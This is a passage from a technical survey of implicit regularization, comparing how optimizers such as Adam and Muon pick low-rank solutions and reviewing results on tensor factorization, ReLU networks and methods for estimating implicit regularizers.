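Singh then tested nine optimizers on matrix sensing. The target was a $40\times40$ matrix of rank 3, and the number of Gaussian measurements was 462, twice the matrix's degrees of freedom. Each optimizer ran at its best step size with three random seeds. The four that respect the rotation all recovered the target better than the five that do not, but the margin was narrow. The worst run in the better group had a relative error of 0.313, and the best run in the other group had 0.337.

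| Optimizer | Relative error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.570 | 14.5 |
| Adam with one shared number per row | 0.461 | 9.0 |
| Scalar Adam | 0.201 | 5.4 |

The Adam variant in the middle row of the table shares one scaling number within each row of weights, which makes it respect the rotation symmetry but still lets different rows move at different speeds. It removes only about 30% of the gap in error between Adam and scalar Adam, so most of the gap comes from the uneven speeds. Gradient descent reaches low-rank solutions by learning the strongest components first, and Adam weakens this ordering by enlarging the steps of weights with small gradients.

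Respecting the rotation is also neither sufficient nor necessary for good recovery. A preconditioned rule from Singh that respects it had an error of 0.61, which was worse than Adam's. A sign-based rule that violates it recovered the target almost perfectly when its step size decreased over a long enough run.

Reducing the step size does not make Adam converge to gradient descent's solution. Singh used gradient descent, Adam and scalar Adam to complete hyperspectral images, which record each pixel at many wavelengths, and stopped the runs at equal training loss. As the step size fell a thousandfold, scalar Adam's solution kept approaching that of gradient descent, while Adam's stopped approaching it and stayed at least 293 times further away in every test. Adam's predictions were not always worse, however. When each method used its best step size, their ranking on hidden entries varied between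 images.

Attention heads in transformers have the same symmetry. A head, which determines which tokens the model draws information from, depends on two weight matrices only through their product. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition from weights that differed only by a rotation in each head, so both copies started as the same function. Under Adam, the copies began to differ at the first step, and their products ended 56% apart. Under stochastic gradient descent, they stayed identical up to rounding error. The change in these products during training had an average effective rank of 12.3 with stochastic gradient descent, 14.2 with scalar Adam and 17.1 with Adam.

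In its idealized form, Muon respects the rotation symmetry of the factors but does not learn stronger directions first. Suppose the target is fully observed, with eigenvalues 4 and 1, and training starts from a small multiple of the identity. The two diagonal entries of each factor must reach 2 and 1. Muon moves both at the same speed, so the weaker direction finishes in about half the time the stronger one needs, whereas gradient descent learns the stronger one first. In Singh's tests, Muon still recovered the target better than gradient descent when the target had rank exactly 3. Gradient descent did better once more than about 4% of the target's squared size lay outside its three leading directions. Learning directions in order of strength is therefore not the only way to find a low-rank matrix, though it is safer when the target has many weak directions.

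Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger (2026), in *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization*, compared how far the optimizers lower the loss, tuning the step size separately for each. On fully observed $100\times100$ targets of rank 15 whose largest nonzero eigenvalue was 25 times the smallest, gradient descent and AdamW (Adam with weight decay) reached losses of about $4\times10^{-11}$, and Muon reached $3\times10^{-6}$. When the ratio was 625, gradient descent failed and AdamW was best. With only 20% of the entries observed, Muon and AdamW were about equal. Muon was clearly better only when the factors had to be non-negative. Since a fully observed target has only one exact fit, the comparison on those targets concerns speed and not the choice of solution.

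Spectral updates can also change which solution training finds, even when the model isn't factorized. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, trained a linear classifier on matrices that contained a class signal plus a random rank-one pattern specific to each example. In the run they plot, with 100 training examples and 45% of the labels wrong on average, idealized Muon and gradient descent both fitted all the labels after one step. When the random patterns shared a singular direction, Muon generalized almost perfectly and gradient descent was close to chance. When the patterns pointed in many directions, gradient descent generalized much better than Muon.

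A small initialization does not guarantee a low-rank solution. The proofs for gradient flow also apply to optimizers that follow the same path at a different speed, but Adam follows a different path.

### Tensor factorization

Tensor factorization is a nonlinear model to which much of the matrix theory carries over. A tensor is an array with any number $N$ of indices, and a matrix is the case $N = 2$. Its rank is the smallest number of products of vectors that add up to it:

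$$T = \sum_{r} w_r^{(1)}\otimes w_r^{(2)}\otimes\dots\otimes w_r^{(N)} .$$

A tensor can represent any function of $N$ discrete variables, with one entry for each combination of inputs. A function of three variables with ten values each is a table of 1,000 entries, and the training examples reveal some of them. The table has rank one if the function is a product $a(x_1)\,b(x_2)\,c(x_3)$, which has only 28 degrees of freedom. Razin and Cohen explain that training the vectors $w_r^{(n)}$ amounts to training a convolutional arithmetic circuit, a type of nonlinear network. In their experiments, gradient descent from a small start tended towards tensors of low rank, although nothing limited the rank.

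*Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization* (2021) explains this by how fast each component grows. Let $\sigma$ be the product of the lengths of one component's $N$ vectors. If these lengths are equal, $\sigma$ follows the same growth law as in an $N$-factor matrix product, $d\sigma/dt = N\sigma^{2-2/N}g$, where $g$ measures how strongly the loss gradient drives the component to grow. The model therefore adds components one at a time, and the steps are more distinct when the initialization is smaller. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* describes the result as a greedy search for low tensor rank.

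The growth law carries over to tensors, but the singular value decomposition does not. The components of a tensor need not be perpendicular, so two of them can overlap and compete to fit the same part of the data. The networks that correspond to tensor factorizations also multiply their hidden values, whereas most networks apply a function such as the ReLU. The quadratic-activation network for which Li, Ma and Zhang proved recovery has a similar limitation, because it is also equivalent to a factorized model.

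### ReLU networks

For ReLU networks the search for a function that training minimizes fails even with one neuron. Consider the model $\max(0, \langle w, x\rangle)$ with three weights and three examples:

- input $(A, 0, 0)$ with target $A$,
- input $(0, B, 0)$ with target $2B$,
- input $(1, -1, 1)$ with target 0.

For any positive $A$ and $B$, the weights that fit the data exactly are $w = (1, 2, w_3)$ with $w_3 \leq 1$. Gradient flow starts from tiny positive weights. If $B$ is much larger than $A$, $w_2$ reaches 2 before $w_1$ has moved much. The neuron then stays inactive on the third example, and the flow ends at about $(1, 2, 0)$. If instead $A$ is very large and $B = 1$, $w_1$ reaches 1 early. The neuron is then active on the third example, which pushes $w_3$ down until the neuron becomes inactive there, and the flow ends near $(1, 2, -0.17)$.

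The two problems have the same fits, but gradient flow converges to a different one in each, so no function of the weights can have its unique minimum among these fits at both. In least squares and in the diagonal network, by contrast, rescaling an example and its target never changes the endpoint of gradient flow.

In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) proved that no explicit function of the weights exactly describes the implicit regularization of a single ReLU neuron trained on squared error. They proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. An approximate description is possible for one neuron. Because the ReLU never decreases, gradient flow never moves the weights farther from any exact fit, so a run that starts near zero ends at weights whose norm is at most about twice that of the smallest exact fit.

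Low rank is also a poor general description. In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) proved that, for most datasets of two examples, gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks can fail to even approximately minimize the rank of the weights. They also proved that sufficiently deep ReLU networks are biased toward low rank in several settings.

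The stepwise order of learning seems more robust. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the account of gradient flow moving between saddles to fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. In this theory, a solution is simple if a network can express it with few hidden units. Step by step, linear networks gain rank, ReLU networks gain kinks, convolutional networks gain kernels, and attention models gain heads. The theory describes the path of training but does not identify a function that the endpoint minimizes.

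### Evidence from trained networks

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracked the singular values of weight matrices in ordinary image, speech and language models during training. In results averaged over three runs, the weights of transformers learning modular addition shifted abruptly to low rank when the validation error fell, the moment of grokking. The timing fits the account of grokking as a late change from lazy to rich training, but it does not show that low rank causes the generalization, since both could result from the network finding better features. Weight decay, which is common in grokking experiments, also lowers the rank by itself.

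Another approach is to estimate the regularizer directly. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, assume that the trained weights minimize the loss $L$ plus an unknown penalty $R$. At such a minimum $\nabla R = -\nabla L$, so one can choose a family of candidate penalties and fit its parameters by regression on the gradient of the loss.

The method recovered the strengths of known ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties in ReLU networks, except when the penalties were very weak or very strong. It also reproduced the theoretical result that stopping gradient descent early in linear regression is equivalent to a quadratic penalty that weakens over training. However, a single ℓ2 penalty explained only a small part of the loss gradient in networks trained on handwritten digits with dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training. When Rudoler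 and colleagues replaced dropout with the fitted penalty and retrained, the networks did not match the original test performance.

Gradient matching would miss the implicit regularization of a factorized model. Gradient flow on the factors follows the gradient of the loss exactly, so there is no deviation to attribute to a penalty, and at an exact fit $\nabla L$ is zero. The preference for low rank comes from how the factors map to their product. Gradient matching can measure what early stopping, dropout or finite steps add to training, but studying the effect of the parametrization requires comparing different parametrizations of the same model.
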